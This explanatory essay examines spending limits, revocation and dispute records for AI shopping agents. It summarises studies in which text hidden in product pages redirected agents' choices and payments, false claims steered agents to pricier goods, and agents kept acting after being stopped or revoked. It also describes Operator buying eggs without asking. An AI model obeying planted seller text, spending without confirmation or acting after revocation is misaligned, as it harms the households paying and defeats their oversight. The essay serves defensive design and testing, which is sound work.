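If people often fail to notice what an agent buys, they depend more on its spending limits. A household that limits each purchase to $50 could still run into three kinds of trouble.

| What goes wrong | Example | What could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A payment breaks a limit | The agent tries to place a $70 order | Software outside the agent that checks each payment |
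| Payments each obey the limit but together defeat its purpose | The agent places twelve $49 orders | A cap on the total |
| The agent makes an in-limit error | The agent buys $48 of cat food for a dog | A person or program that knows what the household wanted |

An issuer or wallet can easily stop the $70 order. Totals are harder to enforce, and wrong purchases are much harder to prevent.

### Why the total matters

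If a household's only limit is a $50 cap on each purchase, an agent can place twelve $49 orders and spend $588. If the household also sets a $400 monthly cap, the agent can place eight of those orders, for $392. The issuer declines the ninth because it would bring the total to $441.

Even without an attack, an agent can make a mistaken payment that its spending limits allow. If a shop's website is slow to confirm a grocery order, the agent might order again, and the household could pay twice with both payments within the limits. *Provable Authority*, the protocol from the identity company ChainIT, treats a payment that times out as having an unknown result and requires the software to find out what happened before it tries again.

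The period a cap covers also matters. If the cap resets on the first of each month, an agent could spend $392 on 31 January and another $392 on 1 February. A cap on any 30 consecutive days would prevent this. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that pay with cryptocurrency, combining a calendar-month cap with caps on any 24 hours and any seven days. A weekly cap of $120 would limit the household's agent to two $49 orders a week, but it would also restrict shopping before a birthday party.

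A cap on total spending also works only if one system counts all of it. An agent with a $400 cap on a card and a separate $200 cap on a shop account can spend $600. Wang's protocol has a similar gap because it keeps a separate limit for each digital currency and never converts between them. An agent with a $400 limit in each of two dollar tokens could spend $800.

### Setting money aside first

Even a single counter can fail if two orders arrive at once. Suppose the household's agent has spent $340 of its $400 monthly limit. It sends a $46 order to the supermarket and a $40 order to the pharmacy at the same moment. If the software checks both orders before recording either, it will approve both, because each is under the remaining $60. The month's spending then reaches $426.

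The fix is to reserve the money during the check. When the software approves the $46 order, it immediately sets that amount aside, which leaves $14, so the $40 order fails. In ChainIT's business example, an agent proposes two $4,000 payments with $5,000 left in its monthly budget. The software handles the requests in order, reserving $4,000 for the first and refusing the second.

Wang's protocol likewise checks the budget and reserves the money in one step. After the software signs a payment and gives it to the agent, it keeps the money reserved even if the payment seems to have stalled, because the agent could still send it. This may leave some of the budget unusable for a while, but releasing the money early would let the agent spend it twice.

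### Budgets for sub-agents

An agent can also hand parts of its job to other agents, known as sub-agents. The household's agent might use one for food and another for cleaning products. If it gives each a copy of its own $400 limit, the three agents can spend $1,200 in total.

Sub-agents' budgets therefore have to come out of the parent's. In Wang's design, the software reserves a sub-agent's limit from the parent's remaining budget and also counts each of the sub-agent's purchases against the parent's budget. If the household's agent has already spent $150, its sub-agents can spend at most $250 in total.

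Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which each sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used, and proves that an agent further down a chain can never do more damage than the one above it. But the proof only compares agents along a single chain. Two sub-agents working in parallel could each spend the same $250, for a total of $500, unless they also share a running total.

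### A design is not a test result

These designs make sense in theory, but that doesn't show how well they work. ChainIT's paper describes the company's own product and uses an invented firm as its example. According to the paper, the protocol can't stop an authorised person from being deceived about what a payment is for.

Wang has written software for AESP and 208 tests of its code, but leaves the experimental results to a later report. The planned experiment would use 1,000 synthetic unauthorised requests and 500 legitimate ones. The goal is to block at least 90% of the unauthorised requests while stopping or delaying no more than 5% of the legitimate ones. About 950 of the unauthorised requests break a single limit, which is the easiest failure to catch. Only about 50 obey every limit individually and cause trouble in combination, so even a very good result would be little evidence that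 AESP can stop harmful purchases that stay within each limit.

Muruaga reports an experiment that tested the controls without relying on the model's judgement, by inserting the attacker's chosen action directly into the agent's work. The controls blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in one standard set of tests. A rule that compared actions with the user's declared task cut the success rate of attempts to manipulate data or settings from 90.5% to 12.1%. The controls also lowered the rate at which agents completed legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

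This is encouraging evidence for checks outside the model, but the tasks were general office and software work rather than shopping on a budget. Muruaga also explicitly excludes poor choices an agent makes within its authority.

### How well agents shop

Most tests of how agents choose between products have used simulated shops. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store called ACES that displayed eight products. In one set of tests, they told agents to stay within a budget or to buy a particular colour or brand, and ran each task 50 times per product category. The newest models at the time, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, almost never broke these instructions.

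The agents did worse when they had to notice small differences for themselves. When one product was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. When one product's rating was 0.1 higher than the others', Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it 28.7% of the time.

Allouah and colleagues then shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied their prices, ratings and labels. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product to the top row raised its chance of selection about as much as halving its price. The agent could therefore be as likely to choose a $48 bag of dog food in the top row as an otherwise identical $24 bag below it, and both are within the household's limit.

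Telling the agents to ignore a product's position on the page didn't help much. However, the main tests used a vague request for a good product for a typical person, so an agent with detailed instructions might choose better. The study also had no human comparison group, and people favour products at the top of the page too.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which agents act for both customers and businesses. The researchers ran it with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or home contractors. Each customer's agent had to find a business that offered everything on a short list at the lowest price. The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price, counting the value as zero if anything on the list was missing.

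When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible score. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 cut the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 with limited reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Across all the models, the agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. This costs the customer nothing if the first offer is as good as the others, but an agent that doesn't wait for other offers can't tell whether it is. One small open model, Qwen3-14b, sometimes bought far too much with no apparent criteria, and a cap on total spending would help with that.

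Bansal and colleagues also tested business descriptions that contained fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, and text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two models that took the first offer every time in some tests, so an agent that resists manipulation can still fail to compare offers.

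Both studies used models from 2025, so their exact percentages may not apply to current agents. Allouah and colleagues found that newer models made fewer simple mistakes, and that trend has probably continued. It's less clear that biases such as a preference for the top row will disappear in the same way.

### Hostile text and AP2

More recent experiments test whether a dishonest seller can mislead an agent that uses AP2, the protocol for signed mandates. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. This never happened without the hidden text, and the signed mandates remained valid throughout.

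Ten trials of one request is a small test, and it measured rankings rather than completed purchases. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger one and followed the attacks through to the signed basket. They tried three kinds of attack on the inexpensive Gemini models that Google's sample AP2 agents use:

- Getting the agent to look up another user's payment details worked 90% of the time.
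- Getting it to assemble a basket that didn't match what the user had seen worked 56% of the time.
- Steering it to a more expensive product with a false factual claim worked 73.3% of the time.

The false claim is the most worrying for spending limits. It contains no instruction that the model could refuse, and the basket matches the shop's listing. If the household asks for dog food and the claim leads the agent to buy a $45 bag instead of a $30 one, the purchase passes every check.

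This attack worked to some extent on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tried, and on Google's consumer assistant. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one model from another company, so developers can evidently train models to resist it. But more expensive or more capable models weren't consistently more resistant, and a household can't tell which agents resist the attack.

Louck and colleagues tested Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present, which sets no limits, so these results don't show that AP2's limits fail. A $50 cap would have blocked any switch to a $60 product. They also designed a defence that blocked two of the attacks without stopping legitimate purchases. Against the third, the false claim, it can only ask the user to confirm spending that the original request didn't authorise, so a household that has already agreed to spend up to $50 might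 never be asked.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues make the same distinction in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2. They require companies to enforce a mandate's limits, including totals when an agent reuses the mandate, but don't assume that those limits capture what the user wanted.

### Eggs and a doll's house

Real purchases have gone wrong in similar ways. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees, without asking him. A $50 spending limit would not have prevented the purchase. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator should have requested confirmation first.

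An older case involved a voice assistant, which is much simpler than an agent. In January 2017, US news outlets reported that a six-year-old in Dallas had chatted to her family's Amazon Echo about a doll's house and cookies, and both were delivered. A $50 limit would have stopped the doll's house, which cost about $170, but probably not the cookies. When a television presenter in San Diego repeated the girl's words on air, viewers complained that their devices had tried to order doll's houses. The devices couldn't distinguish the owner's request from someone else's words, and an agent reading a dishonest product page has roughly the same problem.

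Both cases ended cheaply. They show that unwanted purchases happen, but two stories can't show how often.

### Valid authority can outlive trust

A spending limit reflects how much the user trusted the agent when setting it. *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, argues that an agent can stop being trustworthy while its authority to spend remains valid. Someone might steal the agent's key or manipulate its model, and payments would still pass every check until the user noticed and withdrew permission.

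An agent's behavior can also change without an attack. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from preferring the bottom row of products to preferring the top row when Google replaced the preview version with the official release. An agent that a household watched carefully in January could therefore shop noticeably differently in March under the same mandate.

*SoK* suggests that payment systems should tighten or withdraw an agent's permissions when it departs from its past behaviour. If the household's agent normally orders twice a week and then places five orders in an hour, the wallet could pause it and prompt the household to confirm. This would catch a sudden spree, but not an agent that starts choosing more expensive dog food. It would also interrupt some legitimate orders, such as those for a household expecting guests.

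### When a cap is enough

Defenders of signed limits can accept all of this and reply that a cap still bounds the loss. This is a good answer for small, returnable purchases from known sellers. If the agent can buy only from two supermarkets and a pharmacy, a thief can't send the money to their own account. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the household can usually return it, and the worst outcome is a month of inconvenience. Most weekly shopping fits this description, and the time spent approving every order would probably be worth more to the household than the losses it prevented.

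A spending limit protects less when the harm can exceed the price. A $4 snack containing peanuts is well within the limit but could put a child with an allergy in hospital. A limit also protects less against mistakes involving nonrefundable tickets, irreversible payments, and sellers the household has never used. In these cases, it makes sense to require approval as well. Many businesses already do something similar. PYMNTS reports that 57% of surveyed finance chiefs require two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments.

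A cap also does little about steady overpayment. Suppose the household's groceries should cost $360 a month, but its agent pays 10% too much because it favours certain sellers. The household spends $396 a month, never reaches its cap, and loses $432 a year with nothing unusual to notice.

### Data from real purchases

How much this matters depends on how often agents make errors within their spending limits in practice, which simulations can't measure. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they couldn't find a complete public deployment of AP2.

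If the household's agent places eight $48 orders a month, it places about 96 a year. Mistakes cost about $46 a year before returns if 1% of those orders are wrong, and about $461 if 10% are. A cap and a good returns policy are enough at the 1% error rate, but at 10% the household should probably approve more of the orders itself or find a better agent.

An agent provider could measure the error rate by randomly sampling delivered orders and asking each household whether it would have bought those goods itself. About 3,000 orders would be enough to estimate a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point. Counting returns alone would miss too many errors, since few people return a $5 item bought by mistake. Users also can't report a cheaper product they never saw, so an auditor would need to compare each purchase with the other suitable products available at the time.

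The provider should record how much money each household recovered, whether the household had bought from the seller before, and whether the mistakes came in runs. Ten unrelated mistakes in a year are a nuisance, but a run of ten may have a single cause that one correction would fix. For example, ten mistaken cat food orders in a row suggest that the agent is wrong about the household's pet. Comparing these households with similar ones that do their own shopping would also help, because people buy the wrong things too.

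If agents' mistakes turn out to be rare and scattered, and most of the mistaken purchases can be returned, spending caps are enough for everyday shopping. If agents often make several mistakes in a row, asking for approval the first time an agent buys a new type of product would prevent most of the loss with few interruptions. If the main loss comes from overpaying, neither caps nor approvals would help much, and regular price checks by a company that earns nothing from the sales would be more worthwhile.

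## Does revoking an agent's authority stop the money?

A spending limit caps what a bad agent can cost each month, but a household that no longer trusts its agent will want it to stop spending altogether. Pressing "Disconnect agent" in the provider's app may end only the session, meaning the running program that has been doing the shopping. By then, the agent may have left ways to spend money in seven other places.

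| Layer | Who can close it | What can still happen if only the session ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access credential, which lets the agent into a wallet or shop account | The company that issued it | Another copy of the agent, or a thief, uses it to place orders |
| Sub-agents | The agent provider, or whoever issued their credentials | The sub-agent for cleaning products keeps ordering |
| Payment token | The issuer, card network or wallet | Whoever holds the token pays with it |
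| Signed mandate | The credential provider can refuse it, but AP2 has no message telling it to | Shops and wallets accept it until it expires |
| Purchases authorised but not settled | The seller, by cancelling the order | The $46 of groceries ships and the seller collects the money |
| Card details a seller has stored | The seller can delete them, and the issuer can block the seller | The seller charges the card again |
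| Subscriptions the agent opened | The seller, once the household or the agent cancels | The $14.99 shop membership renews |

The payment token is usually the best thing to cancel first, because the issuer will then decline the next request, whatever the agent's software is doing. But cancelling it doesn't recall orders the agent has already placed or end any contracts.

Revoking an agent's access to a cryptocurrency wallet can take several steps. Stablecoin Insider's *How to Revoke an AI Agent's Access to USDC* (2026) recommends tightening the wallet's transfer limit, then ending the agent's session or spending permission, and finally replacing the credential it signs with. Logging out of Circle's command-line tool clears the login on only one computer, so an agent logged in on a second computer could continue until its seven-day session expires. If the agent can read the inbox where Circle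 sends login codes, it can log in again. Even after all three steps, a payment the agent has already signed may still go through.

### Software that carries on after "stop"

Ending the session doesn't always stop the agent's current task either. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents and found that none reliably prevented further actions after a task was paused, cancelled or timed out. In one type of failure, the task's last action goes through after the software has reported the task as cancelled.

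*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports some small tests in which the agent had already scheduled a dummy action when the order to stop arrived.

- Cancelling the task didn't stop the action in either of two tests.
- Withdrawing the authority behind the task prevented new permissions but didn't stop the action in the one test that tried this.
- Both actions failed when Zhu and Wang also made the receiving service refuse anything that relied on the old authority.

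These tests involved no outside companies, so they don't measure how often real payments go through after revocation. But the same logic applies to payments. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) points out that a user may revoke an agent's authority after the agent last checked it, so the service has to check again when it carries out the action.

Sub-agents need separate treatment because each may have its own credential. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes one solution, in which the parent agent must keep proving that it is live. If the proofs stop, the sub-agents' credentials lapse within a known time, provided that assumptions about clocks and keys hold.

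A sub-agent may also have authority from more than one person. Suppose two flatmates each have an agent, and both agents use the same grocery sub-agent. If one flatmate withdraws permission, the sub-agent should still be able to shop for the other. *VERA* (2026) gives an exact rule. Let *G* be the map of who has authorised whom, and *R* the set of withdrawn permissions. The system should cut off every agent that authority can reach in *G* but can no longer reach once *R* is removed. The grocery sub-agent stays because authority still reaches it through the second flatmate. Zhu and Wang add that the system must explicitly move any continuing work to the second flatmate's authority, or the sub-agent could go on using the first flatmate's.

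### Expiry or a live check

Many services issue access credentials under OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) added a way for the program to ask the issuing service to cancel its credential. In the last draft before publication, Lodderstedt described cancellation as immediate but allowed for a delay in practice, because some servers may be notified before others.

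OAuth often uses two credentials. The agent presents a short-lived access credential each time it acts, and uses a longer-lived refresh credential to get new access credentials. Cancelling the refresh credential should also cancel the access credentials issued under the same permission, but only if the service supports this. Otherwise the agent can keep spending until its current access credential expires.

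The delay happens because a shop can often verify a credential's signature without contacting the company that issued it. This is fast, but the signature stays valid after the user revokes the agent's authority. There are two main ways to deal with this.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a revoked agent keeps its access. If a credential lasts five minutes, the agent loses access within about five minutes, even if nobody tells the shop. But a busy agent has to renew its credential 12 times an hour, and if the issuing service goes down, legitimate shopping soon stops too.

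The shop can instead check a live list that shows whether the credential has been revoked. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2025) specifies a compact format for this list. The issuing company publishes a long string of bits, and each credential contains its own position in the string. The shop downloads the string and looks up that position. At one bit each, a million credentials take up 125 kilobytes before compression. The issuing company doesn't learn which credential the shop is checking, because the shop downloads the whole list. The latest draft was awaiting publication as a standard in November 2026.

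A downloaded list goes out of date, though. If shops refresh it every 15 minutes, a revoked credential may keep working for up to 15 minutes. If a shop can't reach the list at all, it has to either turn away legitimate customers or risk accepting a revoked credential. Taking that risk is reasonable for a $46 grocery order that the household can return, but not for a nonrefundable flight.

Standing spending authority probably needs both status checks and short-lived credentials. A six-month mandate lasts too long to rely on expiry, so wallets and shops should check its status before each payment. The access credential can expire after a few minutes because the agent can renew it without bothering the user. AP2 mandates already use a format that status lists support, but version 0.2 doesn't require anyone to check a list.

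A household may not know which credentials its agents hold. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that would cancel all of a user's credentials at a service and require a new login. This would be useful in an emergency, but it would also disconnect the apps the household wants to keep.

### What an hour's delay can cost

Suppose someone has manipulated the household's agent into buying $50 of goods every five minutes. The household revokes the agent's authority, but the access credential stays valid for another hour. The agent can make 12 more purchases, for a total of $600.

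The $400 monthly cap reduces this loss. If the agent has already used $150 of the cap, it can spend only $250 more, so it makes five purchases and the issuer declines the sixth.

*VERA* suggests estimating how many actions a revoked agent can still take by multiplying its rate of activity by the credential's lifetime plus the time the revocation takes to spread. With a cap, the most the household can lose is

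*L* = min[*av*(*T* + *d*), *C* − *s*],

where *a* is the price of each purchase, *v* the number of purchases an hour, *T* the credential's lifetime in hours, *d* the time the revocation takes to spread, *C* the cap and *s* the amount already spent. Here *d* is zero, so *L* is the smaller of $600 and $250.

| Revocation delay | Loss with no cap | Loss with $250 left under the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
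| 7 days | $100,800 | $250 |
| 1 hour | $600 | $250 |
| 30 minutes | $300 | $250 |
| 10 minutes | $100 | $100 |
| 5 minutes | $50 | $50 |

Shortening the delay from an hour to 30 minutes saves the household nothing, because the agent reaches the cap after 25 minutes. Cutting it to ten minutes saves $150.

The monthly cap also depends on revocation to limit total spending. If nobody revokes its authority in January, the agent can spend the remaining $250 that month and $400 in each of the next five months, for a total of $2,250 by the end of June.

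The table assumes that the cap doesn't reset during the delay. If the household revokes the agent's authority at 11.30 p.m. on 31 January, a calendar-month cap resets halfway through the hour-long delay and the agent can spend the full $600. This is another reason to prefer a cap that applies to any 30 consecutive days.

### Cards that update themselves

A household might try to get rid of an agent for good by asking its bank for a new card number. This may not stop sellers that stored the old one. Visa Account Updater and Mastercard's Automatic Billing Updater can pass the new details on to them:

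1. The issuer reports the new card number or expiry date to the card network.
2. The seller, usually through its bank or payment processor, asks the network about the cards it has stored.
3. The network returns the new details, and the seller uses them for the next charge.

The shop membership that the agent accepted to save on delivery can therefore move to the new card without anyone in the household doing anything. If the seller stored a payment token instead of a card number, the seller may not need an update, because the network can link the same token to the replacement card.

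Services that send sellers new card details probably help most people who lose a card, but they miss some replacements. Einav and colleagues found that subscription businesses lost far more customers than usual when banks replaced cards, which wouldn't have happened if every seller had received the new details.

A household can ask its card issuer to keep the new card details out of the updating service or to block a particular seller. If the agent has had its own payment token from the start, cancelling it stops charges from any seller that stored only that token, but the household still has to cancel the membership.

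### Unlimited allowances in cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency users have years of experience, much of it bad, with standing spending authority. On the Ethereum blockchain, a user who wants an app to move a digital token first grants the app an allowance, which is the most it may take. Each grant costs a network fee, so apps often ask for an unlimited allowance to save users from paying again. To revoke the allowance, the user sets it to zero, which costs another fee.

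*Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) examined 25.4 million of these approvals from before August 2021 and found that 60% were unlimited, while only 1.8% set an allowance to zero. All 22 of the apps studied asked for unlimited allowances by default, and only two let users change the amount. Two others, Curve and Yearn, displayed the amount the user wanted to spend but requested an unlimited allowance.

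Among users of three popular tokens, 97% had left an allowance open, and 22% still held tokens that an approved app could take. These figures measure exposure, not theft. An open allowance does no harm if the app is honest and secure, but an app can become dangerous long after the user has forgotten about it.

Thieves have exploited allowances in two main ways. One is to trick users into granting them. In December 2021, someone altered the website of Badger, an investment app, so that its users unknowingly granted allowances to the thief, and they lost about $120 million. The other is to exploit a security flaw in an honest app that already has allowances from its users. Attackers used such a flaw to steal about $15 million from users of Furucombo in February 2021, and another to steal $44.5 million from users of Multichain in January 2022. Revoking old allowances would have protected people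 from the second kind of theft, but not from a thief whose request they had approved that same day.

These thefts continued after the study. In July 2024, attackers used LI.FI, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, to steal about $11 million from users who had left unlimited allowances open.

Developers have since built better tools. *SoK* describes signed approvals, such as Permit2, that give users finer control over each transfer, and programmable wallets that can enforce a total budget or limit how often an agent pays. Coinbase's spend permissions restrict the token, amount and period, according to Stablecoin Insider. With Permit2, an app's permission can expire automatically. But users commonly give the Permit2 contract an unlimited allowance first, and thieves trick people into signing approvals.

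Better tools may not help much if the defaults stay the same. Wang and colleagues found that only 0.2% of the user behaviour they could classify followed good practice, which meant approving tokens only when needed and spending them promptly. Agent providers should therefore set a modest cap and an end date by default, and shouldn't charge users for withdrawing permission.

### Sellers who haven't heard

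A household may owe money for an agent's purchases even after withdrawing the agent's authority. Under section 3.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority. Apparent authority lasts until the other party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has permission.

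The rule makes sense for human agents. If a housekeeper has bought groceries on a family's account every Monday for a year, the grocer can reasonably fill next Monday's order unless someone has told the shop that the housekeeper has left. The family can easily send that message, and without it the grocer would have trouble knowing that anything has changed.

A pharmacy that has filled an AI agent's orders for months could make the same argument. Courts might not apply section 3.11 directly, because the Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it rather than an agent. But this may not help the household, since the pharmacy could reasonably treat an order from the household's tool as an order from the household.

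So sellers need to know that the agent's authority has been revoked, as do the agent provider and the bank, whose own terms may require notice, as Wells Fargo's do. Few people could list every shop their agent has used, so the provider should notify them all automatically.

Revocation lists could also change when a seller can reasonably believe that an agent still has authority. A large supermarket that could have checked a mandate in under a second but didn't would have trouble arguing that it reasonably relied on the mandate. A small shop with no access to the list would have a better case.

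### Stopping without missing a bill

Cutting an agent off abruptly can also cause problems. If the agent pays the electricity bill and the household revokes its authority the day before the bill is due, the household may have to pay a late fee. An agent cut off partway through booking a holiday may have paid for a nonrefundable hotel but not for the flights.

A pause would reduce these problems. It would block new purchases but keep the agent's settings, and it could let through a few bills the household had listed in advance. The household could investigate a strange order without having to set everything up again if the order turned out to be fine. People might also act sooner if they knew they could undo the pause. Status lists can already mark a credential as "suspended" instead of "invalid", and many banks let customers freeze and unfreeze a card.

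But a pause is too weak if someone has taken over the agent. The attacker could try to use the exception for bills, or wait for the agent to restart. The issuer should enforce a payee and maximum amount for each bill exempt from the pause. A household that suspects an attack should revoke everything and pay its bills by hand.

Providers might also urge users who want to leave to pause instead, as Amazon did on the last page of its cancellation process. If spending restarts automatically after a month, the provider is treating silence as consent. A pause would be safer if it became a full revocation after 30 days unless the user restarted the agent.

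### How to test a stop button

An app can display "Access revoked" long before the last payment goes through. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide revocation into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The company that granted access has recorded the revocation |
| 1 | Its system has queued a message about it |
| 2 | The receiving system has acknowledged the message |
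| 3 | The receiving system has checked and stored it |
| 4 | Every gateway that could let the agent act has started refusing |
| 5 | No further action has gone through during a set period |

In the main experiment, two receiving systems passed revocations on to four gateways each. The researchers then cut the connection between one of these systems and its gateways. That system still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of the agent's 225 attempted actions went through, compared with none when the connection worked.

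Liu and colleagues deliberately broke half of the system, so the 112 actions don't show how often revocation fails in practice. The actions were changes to files and databases, not payments. But the experiment shows that an agent can keep acting after a company receives an acknowledgement of the revocation. In another experiment, an agent that could choose its next step after each result made 145 changes after revocation when the researchers blocked part of the update, and none when they didn't.

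An agent provider could run a similar test with small real payments:

1. Give a test agent every route to the money, including sub-agents, a stored card and a signed mandate, and have it attempt a $1 purchase through each route every few seconds.
2. Check that the purchases work before revoking anything. Otherwise a refusal might just mean that a server is down.
3. Press the same button that customers use, and record when the last payment goes through. Use the issuer's and sellers' records, not the agent's own report.
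4. Repeat the test with a server offline, an order already in the queue and a sub-agent that ignores the instruction to stop.
5. Watch the account for at least one full billing cycle, to catch late settlements and subscription renewals.
6. Check that the user's own card and other agents still work.

The provider should publish the longest revocation delay as well as the average, because the average could be ten seconds even if one household's agent kept spending for an hour. If 300 independent trials produce no late payments, the provider can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% under the conditions it tested. It would still need to repeat the test whenever it added a new wallet or payment method.

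Sometimes a provider won't know whether it has closed every route, because a shop or wallet hasn't replied. Zhu and Wang's design returns one of three results: stopped, not stopped or unknown, and never counts a missing reply as success. A household's app could do the same, perhaps by reporting that the bank and two shops have cut off the agent but the pharmacy hasn't replied yet.

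## Can the records show what was authorised and settle a dispute?

A dispute over a payment made after revocation may depend on a single fact, such as when the household phoned its bank. Other disputes need much more evidence. The law firm FBT Gibbons' *When the AI purchase goes wrong* points out that a user can object to a purchase even when the agent, account and card were all genuine. The agent may have accepted a bad substitute, for example, or signed the user up for a subscription.

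To settle such a dispute, someone has to work out what the household asked for, what the agent did in response and who knew. The records needed for this are spread across several companies.

| Record | Who usually holds it |
| --- | --- |
| The household's instruction | Agent provider |
| The mandate | Agent provider; under AP2, the shop and the credential provider each hold a part |
| What the agent saw and chose | Agent provider |
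| Any approval | The company whose screen the household used |
| The goods ordered and delivered | Shop |
| The payment | Shop, payment processor, card network and issuer |
| Any revocation | Whichever companies the household told |

The issuer often has to decide whether to refund the household, but it usually has only the payment and what the household tells it. AP2 doesn't change this, because it hides the contents of the basket from the issuer to protect the user's privacy. The issuer could confirm that $48 at the supermarket was within the limits without learning that the agent had bought cat food.

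PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney on the Clearing House's November 2026 panel wanted AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. To apply that rule, a bank or court would need to see the instructions, but the provider holds them and would have to pay if the software had exceeded them.

### How AP2's receipts fit together

After a purchase, the shop signs a checkout receipt with the time, the result and an order number. The payment processor signs a payment receipt with a payment number. Each receipt contains a hash of the closed mandate it answers, and both closed mandates contain a hash of the basket the shop signed. Anyone with all the documents can therefore check that they describe the same purchase. In a dispute, AP2 requires these checks:

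1. Verify the checkout mandate's signatures, and check the basket against the user's conditions.
2. Recompute the basket's hash and compare it with the one in the mandate.
3. Check that the checkout receipt matches the closed checkout mandate.
4. Verify the payment mandate, and check that it refers to the same basket.
5. Check that the payment receipt matches the closed payment mandate.

If the supermarket later presented a $48 basket of dog food as what it had sold, the second check would fail.

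The agent or the shop can supply the checkout documents, and the agent, credential provider, card network or payment processor can supply the payment documents. But AP2 doesn't specify how long they must keep the documents, how a bank would request them, or how to resolve the dispute. Its documentation suggests that a bank or shop might one day use a payment's ID to fetch the matching checkout mandate automatically, which would help a bank that has only the payment documents.

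*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of merchant websites' readiness for agents, says that signed mandates exist only where merchants have adopted them.

### What a chained log proves

Mandato, the proxy that Racioppi is building, keeps a log of every action it permits, holds or denies. Each entry records the time, the request, the mandate that applied, the decision and the result of each check. Mandato then chains the entries together. If *r*ᵢ is the content of entry *i* and *H* is a hash function, the entry's hash is

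*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the two together. If someone changes "cat food" to "dog food" in the fifth entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

The company that keeps the log could recalculate those hashes and produce a new chain that looks consistent. Mandato therefore periodically has an outside service timestamp a summary of the log, which a rewritten log wouldn't match. Racioppi acknowledges that this doesn't protect the newest entries. If the timestamps are an hour apart, the company has up to an hour to remove an entry without leaving a trace.

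If a user later decides that a blocked purchase was fine, they can approve it, and Mandato adds a new entry at the end of the record instead of editing the old one.

A hash chain doesn't show that an entry was true when it was recorded. If the provider's software records an approval that never happened, the false entry still gets a valid hash. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, reaches the same conclusion about decision records in general. Brandes also finds that one automatic check accepted a record whose most important fields were all empty, and cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues changing the timing or content of records, or falsifying them.

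A chain can't show that the log is complete either. Racioppi's solution is for the tools to refuse any request that doesn't come through the proxy. This could work for a company's internal systems, but a supermarket takes orders from anyone, so an agent with a stored card number could shop there without the proxy.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that an auditor has to compare the agent's log with a record the agent doesn't write. If the household's agent has its own card, the card statement can easily serve as that record. A $46 charge with no log entry means something is missing from the log. A logged purchase with no charge may be an order that failed or was never placed.

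Log entries can also go missing by accident, if the software permits a payment and crashes before recording it. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines a stricter rule, under which the software gives no answer until it has safely stored the record. The household would then have an entry for every payment the software permitted, but the agent couldn't buy groceries while the log was unavailable.

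### A dispute over $48 of cat food

Suppose the household messages its agent, "We're out of dog food, please order a bag." The agent buys a $48 bag of cat food from the usual supermarket. Nobody notices until someone has opened the bag, and the supermarket won't take it back. The agent made the purchase using AP2, under a mandate that names the permitted shops and the $50 limit but no products.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
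| --- | --- | --- |
| The household's message | The household asked for dog food | Whether another message changed the request |
| Mandate | The agent could spend up to $50 at this supermarket | Whether the household wanted cat food |
| Agent's log | Which products the agent looked at and which one it picked | Why it picked cat food |
| Signed basket and checkout receipt | The supermarket accepted an order for this bag at $48 | Whether the order matched the message |
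| Payment mandate and receipt | The household's card paid $48 for that basket | What the basket contained |
| Delivery record | The supermarket delivered the bag it sold | Who should pay for the mistake |

With these records, the bank can see that the payment was within the limits, and the supermarket can prove that it delivered what the agent ordered. If the provider produces the message, it's also clear that the agent bought the wrong thing.

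The records may not settle whose mistake it was. The supermarket's page might have described the bag as dog food, in which case the supermarket should probably pay. AP2 helps here, because the basket in its sample mandate includes each product's title as well as its ID. If the title was correct, the provider looks responsible. The case is harder if a brand had planted text on the page to steer agents towards its products, and nobody could prove that without a copy of the page as the agent saw it.

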